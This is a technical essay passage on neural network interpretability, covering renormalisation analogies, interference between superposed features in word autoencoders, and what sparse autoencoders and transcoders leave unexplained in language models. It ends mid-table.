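With the power law above, 1,000 examples and no initial label noise, cutting after pattern 500 adds noise of about 0.09. By the formula, the network then learns 97 per cent of pattern 50 and half of pattern 500. Moving the cut to pattern 1,000 and recomputing the noise raises the figure for pattern 50 only to 98 per cent. The exact position of the cut barely matters, because the noise term corrects for it, much as the stronger field corrected for the missing magnets. With ten times as many examples, the half-learned pattern would be near number 5,000, so the amount of data determines the natural cutoff here.

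This is the best example discussed here of renormalisation doing for a network what it does in physics, but it holds only under narrow conditions. Ringel notes that the infinite-width theory needs far more neurons per layer than training examples, which he calls very unrealistic. The result also describes what a network learns on average over possible training sets, so it puts no limit on how a particular trained network responds to a particular input.

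The calculation assumes that a network learns each pattern independently, which can also fail in finite networks. Suppose the target depends on one hidden direction among 50 inputs, through a linear term and a small cubic term. An infinitely wide network learns the two terms separately, and learning the cubic one takes on the order of $50^3 = 125{,}000$ examples. A finite network can find the direction from the linear term, after which the cubic term is much easier to learn. Removing one pattern can therefore affect how well a finite network learns another.

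In 2021, Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel reported another kind of separation of scales in some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. This separation is between individual neurons and the average over many neurons, whereas a spectral gap separates large eigenvalues from small ones. In Ringel's account of a two-layer network, each neuron responds to the average behaviour of the rest of the network, and the rest responds to the average over neurons, which is a kernel that adapts to the data. If 1,000 neurons fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates about 3 per cent as much as a single neuron does. The tests he lists include a three-layer network learning to imitate another network, and a five-layer network on a standard set of small photographs.

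The average can fail when the neurons stop behaving alike. In one of Ringel's experiments, a network with 1,000 neurons and 50 inputs learns a linear target plus a cubic term with a coefficient of −0.05. Changing the coefficient to +0.05 brings the network close to a phase transition. Greenspan and colleagues describe related work in which, during such a transition, the neurons' inputs change from one bell-shaped distribution to a mixture of several, so one average no longer describes all the neurons. A small cubic term may therefore determine whether the coarse description works.

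A pruning experiment that Ringel described before its publication comes closest to directly testing the effect of discarding small eigenvalues. Removing the low-eigenvalue directions from hidden layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, performed nearly as well as an earlier pruning method. This suggests that those directions matter little for typical accuracy, but pruning does not identify the most damaging change along them.

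### Features that share an eigenspace

A spectrum can also show which features interfere. Ivanov and colleagues use an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the matrix they study is

$$F = \sum_i w_i w_i^{\top}.$$

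The matrix has eigenvalue 2 along the coin axis and 3/2 in the plane of the hand game. Each eigenspace contains one group of features. The two eigenspaces are perpendicular, so the hand game cannot interfere with the readout of the coin.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that features must sort themselves into eigenspaces in this way when they use all the available room. They measure the room that a feature takes up by its fractional dimensionality,

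$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has the value 1. Each hand-game feature has the value 2/3 and each coin feature has 1/2, and the values of all these features add up to 3, the number of dimensions. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and when it reaches that limit, each feature lies within a single eigenspace. In 3,200 training runs of small networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the total came close to the limit throughout. When features were very rare, a few of them spread over several eigenspaces.

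This gives an analyst a place to cut without creating interference, but no basis for choosing which side to keep. If the five features vary independently and equally, the activation variance along each eigenvector of $F$ is proportional to its eigenvalue. Keeping only the direction with the highest variance preserves the coin and loses the whole hand game, although all five features are equally common and important. The coin axis has the larger eigenvalue because it holds two features per dimension, while the hand game's plane holds one and a half.

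Sorting features into eigenspaces can also fail to separate features that do not interfere. Two triangles in perpendicular planes, for example, have the same eigenvalue and so fall into one eigenspace. If 1,024 features formed 512 perpendicular pairs of opposites, they would all fall into a single eigenspace, and the theorem would not separate any of them. Ivanov and colleagues also state that they have confirmed full use of the available room only in toy models, and that nobody has yet directly measured the sorting into eigenspaces in larger models.

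### The missing regulator

A field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* objected that it skips a step. Calculations in quantum field theory often give infinite answers, and physicists first make them finite with a regulator, for example by ignoring all momenta above some value. The answers then depend on that arbitrary value. Renormalisation, in the commenter's sense, redefines the measured constants of the theory so that this dependence disappears. Anyone who proposes to renormalise a network should therefore name the regulator and justify it.

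The authors' replies were only partly satisfying. One reply was that in discrete systems a rule for grouping parts into blocks replaces the regulator, and that a single layer of a network can be this rule. The commenter answered that a lattice is a regulator too. In the other reply, the authors suggested two possible cutoffs, the ratio of a network's depth to its width and a scale that comes from the data, and conceded that how the two fit together still needs work. The commenter had already suspected that the depth-to-width ratio might only rank the terms of an approximation by size, which is different from setting a cutoff.

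Networks do not produce infinities, so they may not need a regulator in the strict sense. An analyst can still test a cutoff by moving it and correcting the remaining parameters. Predictions about the chosen observable should then stay nearly the same. The infinite-width calculation in the example above passes this test. To apply the test to a language model, an analyst would first need a correction rule for that model's cutoff.

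### How networks compare with turbulence

Turbulence closures work without a gap between scales because waves can be ordered by size, energy passes mostly between neighbouring sizes, the same power laws hold over a wide range, and one equation governs the whole flow. Networks meet these conditions to varying degrees.

Power-law spectra are evidence against a gap, but they may help meet the third condition, because a regular decline in the eigenvalues could let an analyst estimate the tail from the part above the cut. The dynamic turbulence model similarly uses resolved eddies to estimate the effect of smaller ones. Ringel also notes that the performance of different architectures improves with size in similar ways, but he leaves open whether such power laws show that networks share a common large-scale theory.

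The order by size has several competing versions. Locality is harder to establish because it depends on what counts as near. Two words can be close in a sentence, in meaning or according to a kernel, and attention can link words that are far apart in the text. Greenspan and colleagues warn that a poor choice of distance could produce a coarse description full of long-range influences, as happened with the grid of magnets. In the finite network that used a linear term to learn a cubic one, a coarse pattern influenced a finer one, but nobody knows whether such influence generally stays between neighbouring scales.

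Each layer has its own weights, which already breaks the condition that one rule applies everywhere, and different parts of a network may also do different jobs. Another commenter on *Renormalization Redux* compared the task to understanding a tiger from chemical measurements taken all over its body, where an overall average would miss the organs. The authors replied with an example from semiconductors. Physicists can describe the regular crystal with one theory, treat the few impurities nearest to a point of interest individually, and treat the distant ones as noise. Similarly, an analyst would work out the few circuits that matter for one behaviour and summarise the rest of the network statistically. The authors hope this will work in machine learning but do not claim to have done it.

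## Interference between correlated features in a word autoencoder

Most of the theory of superposition deals with rare, independent features, whose interference resembles noise. Words in real text are correlated, so Prieto and colleagues used them to study interference between correlated features.

### Filtering interference with a threshold

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. Their inputs were lists of $n$ feature strengths. Each strength was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, in most experiments independent of the rest. The autoencoder squeezes the list $a$ into $d$ dimensions with a matrix $W$, expands it again with the same matrix transposed, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias) to each entry and applies a ReLU:

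$$\hat a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W a + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix gives the direction of feature $i$. Training also sets the column's length, so the readout of feature $i$ is now $\|w_i\|^2 a_i$ plus the interference.

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative false readouts, as in the triangle, and a negative bias can push small positive ones below zero. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon and feature 1 is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. If every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, feature 1 reads 1 and the other four read 0. But the threshold distorts weak signals, so at strength 0.5 feature 1 reads only 0.28.

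A linear decoder cannot filter out interference as a ReLU decoder can. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare the two on a pair of features that share one dimension. If the features have opposite directions, the network stores the difference $a_1 - a_2$. The best linear decoder then recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are active. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, the ReLU decoder leaves about half a per cent of the variance unexplained.

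Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how much a nonlinear function can improve an autoencoder. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, $t^k$, and use independent features whose strengths are as likely to be negative as positive. The power leaves a readout of 1 unchanged but shrinks smaller ones. With 100 dimensions, overlaps are around 0.1, and cubing turns a false readout of 0.1 into 0.001. If each feature is active with a very small probability $p$, and there are more than $d^k$ features, the best possible improvement over always answering zero is of order $pd^k$. A linear autoencoder, or one with perpendicular directions, improves by only order $pd$. The proof uses a very orderly set of directions, and they doubt that training would find it.

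### The size of the interference for random directions

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average overlap of zero and a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt d$. Suppose $S$ features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps with feature $j$ are independent. The variances of their contributions add up, so the interference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{S/d}.$$

For 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.11. It does not depend on the total number of features, but that total determines how many readouts can go wrong. With 100,000 features and a detection threshold of 0.5, a normal distribution gives about 0.3 false detections per input. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the number to about 330.

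Better-chosen directions would not help much. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a lower limit on the largest overlap in any set of directions, which approaches $1/\sqrt d$ when features far outnumber dimensions. In the paper's autoencoders, trained on independent features, the loss from overlaps fell as $1/d$ for a wide range of feature frequencies, and the paper reports a good match with four families of language models. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) fixes the directions at random, so the interference behaves as noise by assumption.

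Like the 0.5 in the earlier example with 100 active features, 0.11 is the typical interference. If 50 overlaps of typical size all had the same sign, the interference would be $50/64 = 0.78$. Keeping this sum small requires $d$ to be much larger than $S^2$, whereas keeping the typical interference small requires only that $d$ be much larger than $S$. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report that a linear decoder guaranteed to work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of active features.

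Even with random directions, the noise depends on how the analyst reads the features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. If every active feature had a strength of 1, the formula would give a standard deviation of 0.21, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce over 140 false detections per input. But the paper's linear classifiers, each trained to detect one of the 4,096 most frequent features, had an average precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.97. A classifier can use a direction other than the feature's own, so it can partly avoid features that often interfere.

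### When interference is proportional to the signal

Prieto and colleagues built their inputs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed prepositions and other very common words, then kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which of these words occur in them. There were 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. The features are the words themselves, so the researchers know exactly which are present in each sample. The correlations between features come from real text. They trained both the autoencoder described above and a linear version without the ReLU on these lists.

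The linear version shows how interference can help. If we measure each word's value $a_i$ from its average, the bias drops out. The best linear autoencoder keeps the $d$ patterns of co-occurrence with the largest variance (the top principal components) and discards the rest. $W^\top W$ is then the projection onto these patterns, with the squared lengths $\|w_i\|^2$ on its diagonal and the overlaps elsewhere.

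Now suppose that the covariance matrix of the words, which records how each pair of words varies together, has rank at most $d$. All the variation then lies within $d$ patterns, so the projection returns every input unchanged. For word $i$,

$$a_i = \|w_i\|^2 a_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,a_j.$$

The sum is the interference. Moving the first term to the other side gives

$$\text{interference}_i = (1-\|w_i\|^2)\,a_i.$$

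The interference is a fixed multiple of the signal, and it and the word's own contribution add up to exactly the full readout. For example, if two words always occur together, one dimension is enough for both. They share a direction with squared length 1/2, so each word contributes half of its own readout and half of its partner's.

Interference between the same feature directions can be noise for one kind of data and signal for another. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the squared lengths are 2/3 and the overlaps are −1/3. The interference with feature 1 is $-(a_2+a_3)/3$, where $a_i$ is feature $i$'s deviation from its average. If the features vary independently, this is unrelated to $a_1$. But if exactly one of the three is active on every input, the deviations add up to zero, so $a_2+a_3=-a_1$ and the interference is $a_1/3$.

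In real text, the covariance matrix is only approximately low-rank. The interference is then $(1-\|w_i\|^2)a_i - \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the word's value that lies outside the $d$ patterns. This error shrinks as the patterns account for more of the variance.

Features that occur together help one another in this way only if their strengths are also correlated. If two features always appear together but with independent signs, knowing one strength does not help predict the other. For strengths of roughly this kind, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that the improvement over answering zero is at most of order $d$, whichever features occur together. The word data avoid this problem because every word that is present has the value 1.

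Elhage and colleagues had already tested groups of features that appear together, but with strengths drawn independently within each group. Given enough room, their autoencoders made the directions within a group perpendicular, which removes the interference between correlated features instead of using it. With less room, correlated features ended up side by side, and with too little room they merged into a single direction for their principal component. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the earlier data, in which every principal component carried substantial variance, so discarding any of them made the reconstruction much worse.

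### The effect of weight decay

Whether a ReLU autoencoder filters interference or exploits it depends partly on how strongly training penalises large weights. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For this autoencoder, that sum is $\sum_i \|w_i\|^2$. Filtering requires each represented feature to keep a squared length $\|w_i\|^2$ of about 1, so the sum for $n$ features is about $n$. If the autoencoder instead exploits interference by projecting onto $d$ patterns, the squared lengths are the diagonal entries of the projection, which add up to $d$. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 with the projection.

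The arrangement of features also depends on the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder placed the features in a circle, as the linear one did. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter out interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

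On the Wikipedia data, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened in 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which can distort distances, although two other mapping methods also showed clusters.

In the experiments of Liu, Liu and Gore, where features occurred independently, strong weight decay instead reduced the number of features that the autoencoder represented. This makes sense because independent features share no patterns that a few dimensions could capture, so the remaining way to reduce the weights is to drop features. Weight decay can therefore either reduce superposition or make its interference more useful, depending on the data.

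### Months, "Christmas" and "Beatles"

Correlations between words shape the directions learned for them. In the Wikipedia samples, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the twelve months form a circle when plotted along their two main axes of variation. A ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that form the same circle. "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they usually occur.

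The autoencoder uses interference to reconstruct "Christmas" in some inputs and filters it out in others. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructs it at about 0.2 instead of 1. When "December" and "Day" also occur, their interference makes up part of the difference. If "December" occurs without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU keep the readout of "Christmas" close to zero. If all twelve months occur, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel out.

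| Word | Words that support it | Reconstruction without support | Samples with the word in which interference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | December, Day | About 0.2 | 81% |
| Beatles | Words from the same context | Close to zero | 81% |
| mbar (a unit of pressure) | barometric, inHg | Fails in unusual contexts | All |

These comparisons are Prieto and colleagues' strongest evidence because they measure the same word with and without the words that usually appear with it. The autoencoder explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames on the validation samples, but it can barely reconstruct these words alone. If interference were only noise, words would be easiest to reconstruct alone.

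Their other main test provides weaker evidence. They trained a linear decoder on the ReLU autoencoder's compressed vectors, and it recovered 98 per cent of the variance of the months. They count this as "linear superposition", in which features overlap but a linear decoder can still read them, because no two months had perpendicular directions. But a word whose direction is nearly perpendicular to all others would pass the same test even if interference contributed nothing.

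### What a closure has to include

Suppose an analyst predicts the next layer from each word's own contribution and drops the interference. If the covariance matrix has rank at most $d$, this rule uses $\|w_i\|^2 a_i$, but the network receives $a_i$. The squared lengths sum to $d$, so with 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions they average 0.1, and the rule would miss nine-tenths of the average word's readout. Adding zero-mean noise would not correct this, because the error always has the same sign as the signal.

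The analyst can correct the rule exactly by replacing $\|w_i\|^2$ with 1. This adds no variables, so correlated interference can make the short rule more accurate without making it longer. The stronger field in the row of magnets was the same kind of correction. In real text, the analyst would have to fit the coefficient to data, and could reduce the remaining error by adding "December" to the rule for "Christmas". Only the error left after these corrections is a candidate for the noise term.

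The random-direction estimate can also be badly wrong for correlated words. If training has given positive overlaps to words that often appear together, ordinary text can contain the kind of combination that gives 0.78 rather than 0.11.

Absorbing interference changes what a readout means. A high readout for "Beatles" can come largely from other words about the band, so it partly estimates how likely the word is in that context. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with less than 30 per cent of their variance explained formed clusters by meaning. The directions for these words show the general subject but don't reliably show whether the particular word is present.

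Sparse autoencoders show a related trade-off. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations in their artificial data, the sparse autoencoders explained more of the variance but became slightly worse at detecting individual features. They see this as consistent with earlier findings that sparse autoencoders merge correlated features into one. Better prediction may thus come with variables that are harder for an analyst to interpret. However, their benchmark gives correlated features random directions, so it does not reproduce the arrangement Prieto and colleagues found.

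A rule fitted to one collection of text can fail on another, as with the French texts about Tokyo. If a new text contains only one of the two words that always occur together in training, the linear autoencoder gives both a readout of 1/2, so the readouts don't show which word is present. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that interference aligns less well with the signal when a sample's correlations differ from those in the training data.

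### How much carries over to language models

Most words in the experiment still relied on filtering. In an 800-dimensional autoencoder, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Presumably neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,400 or so. Frequent words make up a large share of any text, so the linear group would carry more weight if every occurrence were counted. A word that needs a nonlinear decoder can still benefit from interference. Both mechanisms act on "Christmas", for example, and the researchers say they cannot yet predict in general which will dominate.

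Some of the researchers' choices favour useful interference. They merged 20 lines or paragraphs into each sample, which strengthens the correlations between words. When they increased the amount of text per sample, each sample contained more words, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU autoencoder's output. They also obtained clusters of related words, and a circle for the days of the week, from a second collection of web text with samples half as long.

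A language model differs from this autoencoder in ways that matter for closure. The autoencoder ignores word order, its features are known in advance, and its only task is to reproduce its input. It also has no later layers, so the experiment cannot show whether a corrected rule would stay accurate as its errors pass from one layer to the next. Prieto and colleagues found the clusters and the circle of months in a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions. But they trained it to predict which words had already appeared in the text, so its task was also to record word presence. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports signs of a filtering mechanism in actual language models.

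Overlaps between directions can also be useful for reasons unrelated to correlations in the input. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish "incidental" interference, where features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from "structural" interference, where the shared dimensions represent a relationship such as the order of the weekdays. Prieto and colleagues give an example with uncorrelated inputs. They trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The directions representing the cities inside the network formed a map. Keeping only the map coordinates, which discarded over 90 per cent of the dimensions, reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent. Removing the coordinates reduced it to 22 per cent.

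An analyst who treated the overlaps between these cities as noise would therefore discard the quantities that the network uses to answer. Fitting a correction based on which cities appear together would not help, since that pattern contains no information about the map. Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing the geometry of the features with how often they occur together. The two match for the months but not for the cities, which points to coordinates that the network learned for the task.

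## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in language models

No one has a complete list of a language model's features, as Prieto and colleagues had in advance for their word data, so an analyst relies on the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE splits an activation into $h = \sum_i a_i v_i + r$, where the strengths $a_i$ are the resolved variables and the remainder $r$ is the unresolved part. If the strengths are nearly enough to predict what the model does next, deleting $r$ should make little difference. To test this, a researcher runs the model on ordinary text, replaces $h$ with its reconstruction $h - r$ at one layer, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Almost any change to an activation does some damage, so the researcher repeats the run with a random error of the same length as $r$. If deleting $r$ does more damage, $r$ must point in directions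 to which the later layers are unusually sensitive.

### What counts as a random error

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced the residual stream of GPT-2 small with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction. This gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as random errors did, and he called the SAE errors pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated his experiment on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the gap, but found that much of it came from the choice of random error.

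Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions but vary in only ten, and the later layers respond only to those ten. Only about a tenth of a random error's squared length then lies in dimensions that affect the output. The remainder left by the autoencoder is part of a real activation, so it may lie entirely within those ten. For small errors, KL divergence grows in proportion to squared length, so deleting such a remainder would increase KL divergence about ten times as much as a random error of the same length, even if the remainder were an arbitrary vector within the ten dimensions.

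Lee and Heimersheim therefore took the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and scaled it to the length of $r$. This closed most of the gap. At layer 6, these errors did nearly the same damage as the SAE reconstructions, but the match varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) later summarized the result by saying that the effect "disappears", which is a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

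The remainder thus looks much like a random mixture of the model's own features. This makes it less mysterious, but an analyst still can't ignore it, because such a mixture significantly disrupts the model.

The length of the remainder, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, is also a poor guide to its importance. Lee and Heimersheim tested "end-to-end" SAEs, which train on the model's predictions instead of on the activations. These SAEs generally leave a larger remainder than ordinary SAEs but change the predictions less. When the researchers stretched these remainders, the KL divergence from the original predictions stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two activations at the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average. An end-to-end SAE might produce the right prediction through different computations in the later layers,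 so one version also trains on the activations of those layers.

Standard scores can hide what an SAE fails to capture. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes middle-layer SAEs whose explained variance rose with scale while the model's behaviour got worse when their reconstructions replaced its activations. It attributes the rise to higher activation variance. For example, if the squared error doubles from 10 to 20 while the variance grows from 100 to 400, explained variance rises from 90 to 95 per cent. The log is weak evidence about SAEs in general, but the arithmetic is a good reason to measure behaviour directly.

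Behavioural scores can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. A common one compares the loss from using the reconstruction with the loss from removing the activation. If removing the activation raises the model's loss from 3 to 11 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.4, the SAE recovers 95 per cent of the loss, even though an increase of 0.4 multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

### How predictable the remainder is

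Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the remainder. They ran two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of text and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map from the activation $h$ to the remainder $r$ on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. For the Gemma SAEs, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the remainder's variance, and it explained less for larger dictionaries. Across all the models, a linear formula explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the remainder's squared length for most SAEs. Small and large dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly.

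They split the remainder into the part that the linear map predicts and the part that it misses, and found several differences.

| | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that a new SAE trained on it leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's features | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Effect on the model's loss | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |
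| Larger dictionary, same number of active features, middle layers | Shrinks | Stays about the same |

They infer that the linear part includes features the dictionary has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of these features. If the pattern in the last row continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear part.

Predicting the remainder from $h$ does not establish closure, because $h$ still contains the discarded information. Suppose the dictionary lacks one feature, with strength $a_3$ and a direction $v_3$ perpendicular to all the others. The remainder is then $a_3 v_3$, and a linear map recovers it perfectly from $h$. But if $a_3$ is independent of the strengths of the features in the dictionary, no rule that uses only those strengths can predict it.

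A harmless remainder can also be predictable. If the SAE underestimates every strength by 10 per cent, the remainder is one-ninth of the reconstruction, and the coarse rule can correct for it by multiplying by a constant. Engels and colleagues checked for this and found that the Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. But the predicted remainder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, and shrinkage alone would have given a value near 1.

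Closure requires the listed strengths to predict the remainder. If the strengths at earlier layers help, their contribution is a memory term. Engels and colleagues came closest to measuring this term. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, they tried to predict the remainder from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. Each of these earlier components explained between 6 and 10 per cent of the remainder. The fit was linear and went back only one layer, so including more layers might explain more. The reconstruction at layer 20 explained half of the nonlinear part of the remainder, but they warn that this result may be misleading because the nonlinear part is defined using the reconstruction.

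### A poor dictionary or a network without closed features

These results might come from a poor dictionary even if the network has a good set of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE that could use 11 features at a time found all 50 directions. An SAE that could use only five mixed correlated features, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary under the same limit. Training for accurate reconstruction therefore favours the wrong features when the limit is too low. In a smaller version of the experiment, an SAE that started with the correct features moved away from them during training.

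The features in this experiment do not overlap, so a large remainder is not in itself a sign of superposition. If 11 perpendicular features are active at strength 1 and the SAE can use only five, the other six make up 55 per cent of the activation's squared length. They form a highly structured remainder, even if the dictionary contains all of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. This may partly explain why Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part stayed constant when they enlarged the dictionary but shrank when the SAEs could use more features at once. However, raising the limit too far also mixes features.

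A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can leave no remainder and still identify the wrong features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions and are active at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The activation contains only their difference, so the SAE assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but an analyst would conclude that the second feature was absent. The error hardly matters for closure, because the next layer also receives only the difference, but it matters a great deal for finding out what the input contained. The paper shows that SAEs in general recover the true features only when these are extremely rare.

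None of the five kinds of SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested on their artificial benchmark recovered the features perfectly. The kind that recovered them best was poor at reconstructing the activations. Another kind, which picks its features one after another, improved its reconstruction by fitting the superposition noise. The dictionaries had only a quarter as many entries as there were features, so some unexplained remainder was unavoidable.

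Better methods may reduce what SAEs leave unexplained. A standard SAE estimates each feature's strength in a single pass. When two features' directions overlap, the evidence for one depends on whether the other is present, and Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that a single projection cannot fully account for this. Their method revises its estimates repeatedly and changes how the dictionary is learned. On Gemma-2-2B, its features kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 entries, while those of standard SAEs largely levelled off.

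The dictionary is probably a bigger obstacle than the estimates of feature strength. When Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary fixed and improved only those estimates, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent and the nonlinear part hardly changed. Vafaii and colleagues measured how well single features detect and edit concepts, so their results leave open whether the part their features leave unexplained does less damage.

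A remainder test evaluates an SAE and a network together, so a bad result cannot rule out a closed set of features that a better dictionary would find. A good result would be more informative, provided the test covered the inputs and outputs the analyst cares about.

### Error nodes

Researchers can also keep what the features leave unexplained in the description. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token separately, with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then trace how features influence one another in this replacement model. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the work, also titled *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model with the largest transcoder has the same most probable next token as the original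 model on only half of the prompts.

To explain a single prompt, the researchers use a local version. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adds the reconstruction error back at each layer, so the MLP outputs are exactly right. The added errors appear in the graph as error nodes, whose values come from running the original model on that prompt. The graph matches the model's answer, but its features alone could not have predicted it.

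*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines SAE error nodes in Gemma-2 2B on a grammar task. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". Removing the error nodes in the residual stream destroyed the model's performance, while removing those in the MLP and attention outputs did much less harm. But restoring a narrow group of SAE features in the later middle layers fully restored performance. The errors therefore seem to act through particular later features, in the way that the matrix $A_{ru}$ passes unresolved information to the resolved part. The paper suggests that the errors contain half-finished computations spread over several layers.

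A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggested instead that deleting the errors produces unnatural activations that later layers cannot process. The researchers replied that copying error nodes from a prompt with the other verb form pushes the model towards that form, so the errors seem to contain information about the prompt. Both explanations could be partly right, and the results are preliminary.

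The same study shows how an average can mislead. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes reproduced 83 per cent of the model's performance on average, but prompts on which the model was unsure inflated this figure because they bring the score's denominator close to zero. On the 16,433 prompts where the model was confident, the average was 53 per cent. Few of these prompts scored near that average, as the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

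### Dictionaries that span several layers

Each feature in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This resembles the memory equation for a layered network, where a separate kernel links each earlier layer to each later one. An 18-layer model has $18\times19/2 = 171$ such links, counting those within a layer, and the transcoder learns a set of output directions for each.

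These direct links make the graphs simpler. In the 18-layer model, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer. The share of paths that avoid error nodes, weighted by strength, rose from 0.37 to 0.61. So information from earlier layers replaces part of the remainder, but almost two-fifths of the influence still passes through errors.

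The shorter paths may be partly an artefact. Suppose feature A causes feature B at the next layer, and B causes C at the layer after that. A cross-layer transcoder can let A write the effects of both steps directly. B then doesn't have to be active, which lowers the penalty on active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose mechanism is known. It also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders can imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. The work began as a one-week project, so this second claim needs more testing.

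Physicists do the same thing deliberately when they introduce a memory term. They eliminate B and express its effect through earlier values of A, and the description stays exact. The shortened path may therefore be a good closure, but it is misleading when an analyst treats it as the mechanism. Anything that changes B without changing A, such as an edit to the model's activations, will have effects that the shortened path cannot predict.

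### Counting how often overlapping features meet

So far, the remainder has served as the unresolved part. The features inside the reconstruction also interfere with one another, and researchers usually measure this by the overlap between their directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap alone is the wrong measure, because two overlapping features do not interfere if they are never active together. They define the "effective interference" between features $i$ and $j$ as

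$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap $v_i\cdot v_j$, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs that activate both features, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Three invented feature pairs show how the ranking changes.

| Pair | Overlap | Both active | Average product of strengths | Effective interference |
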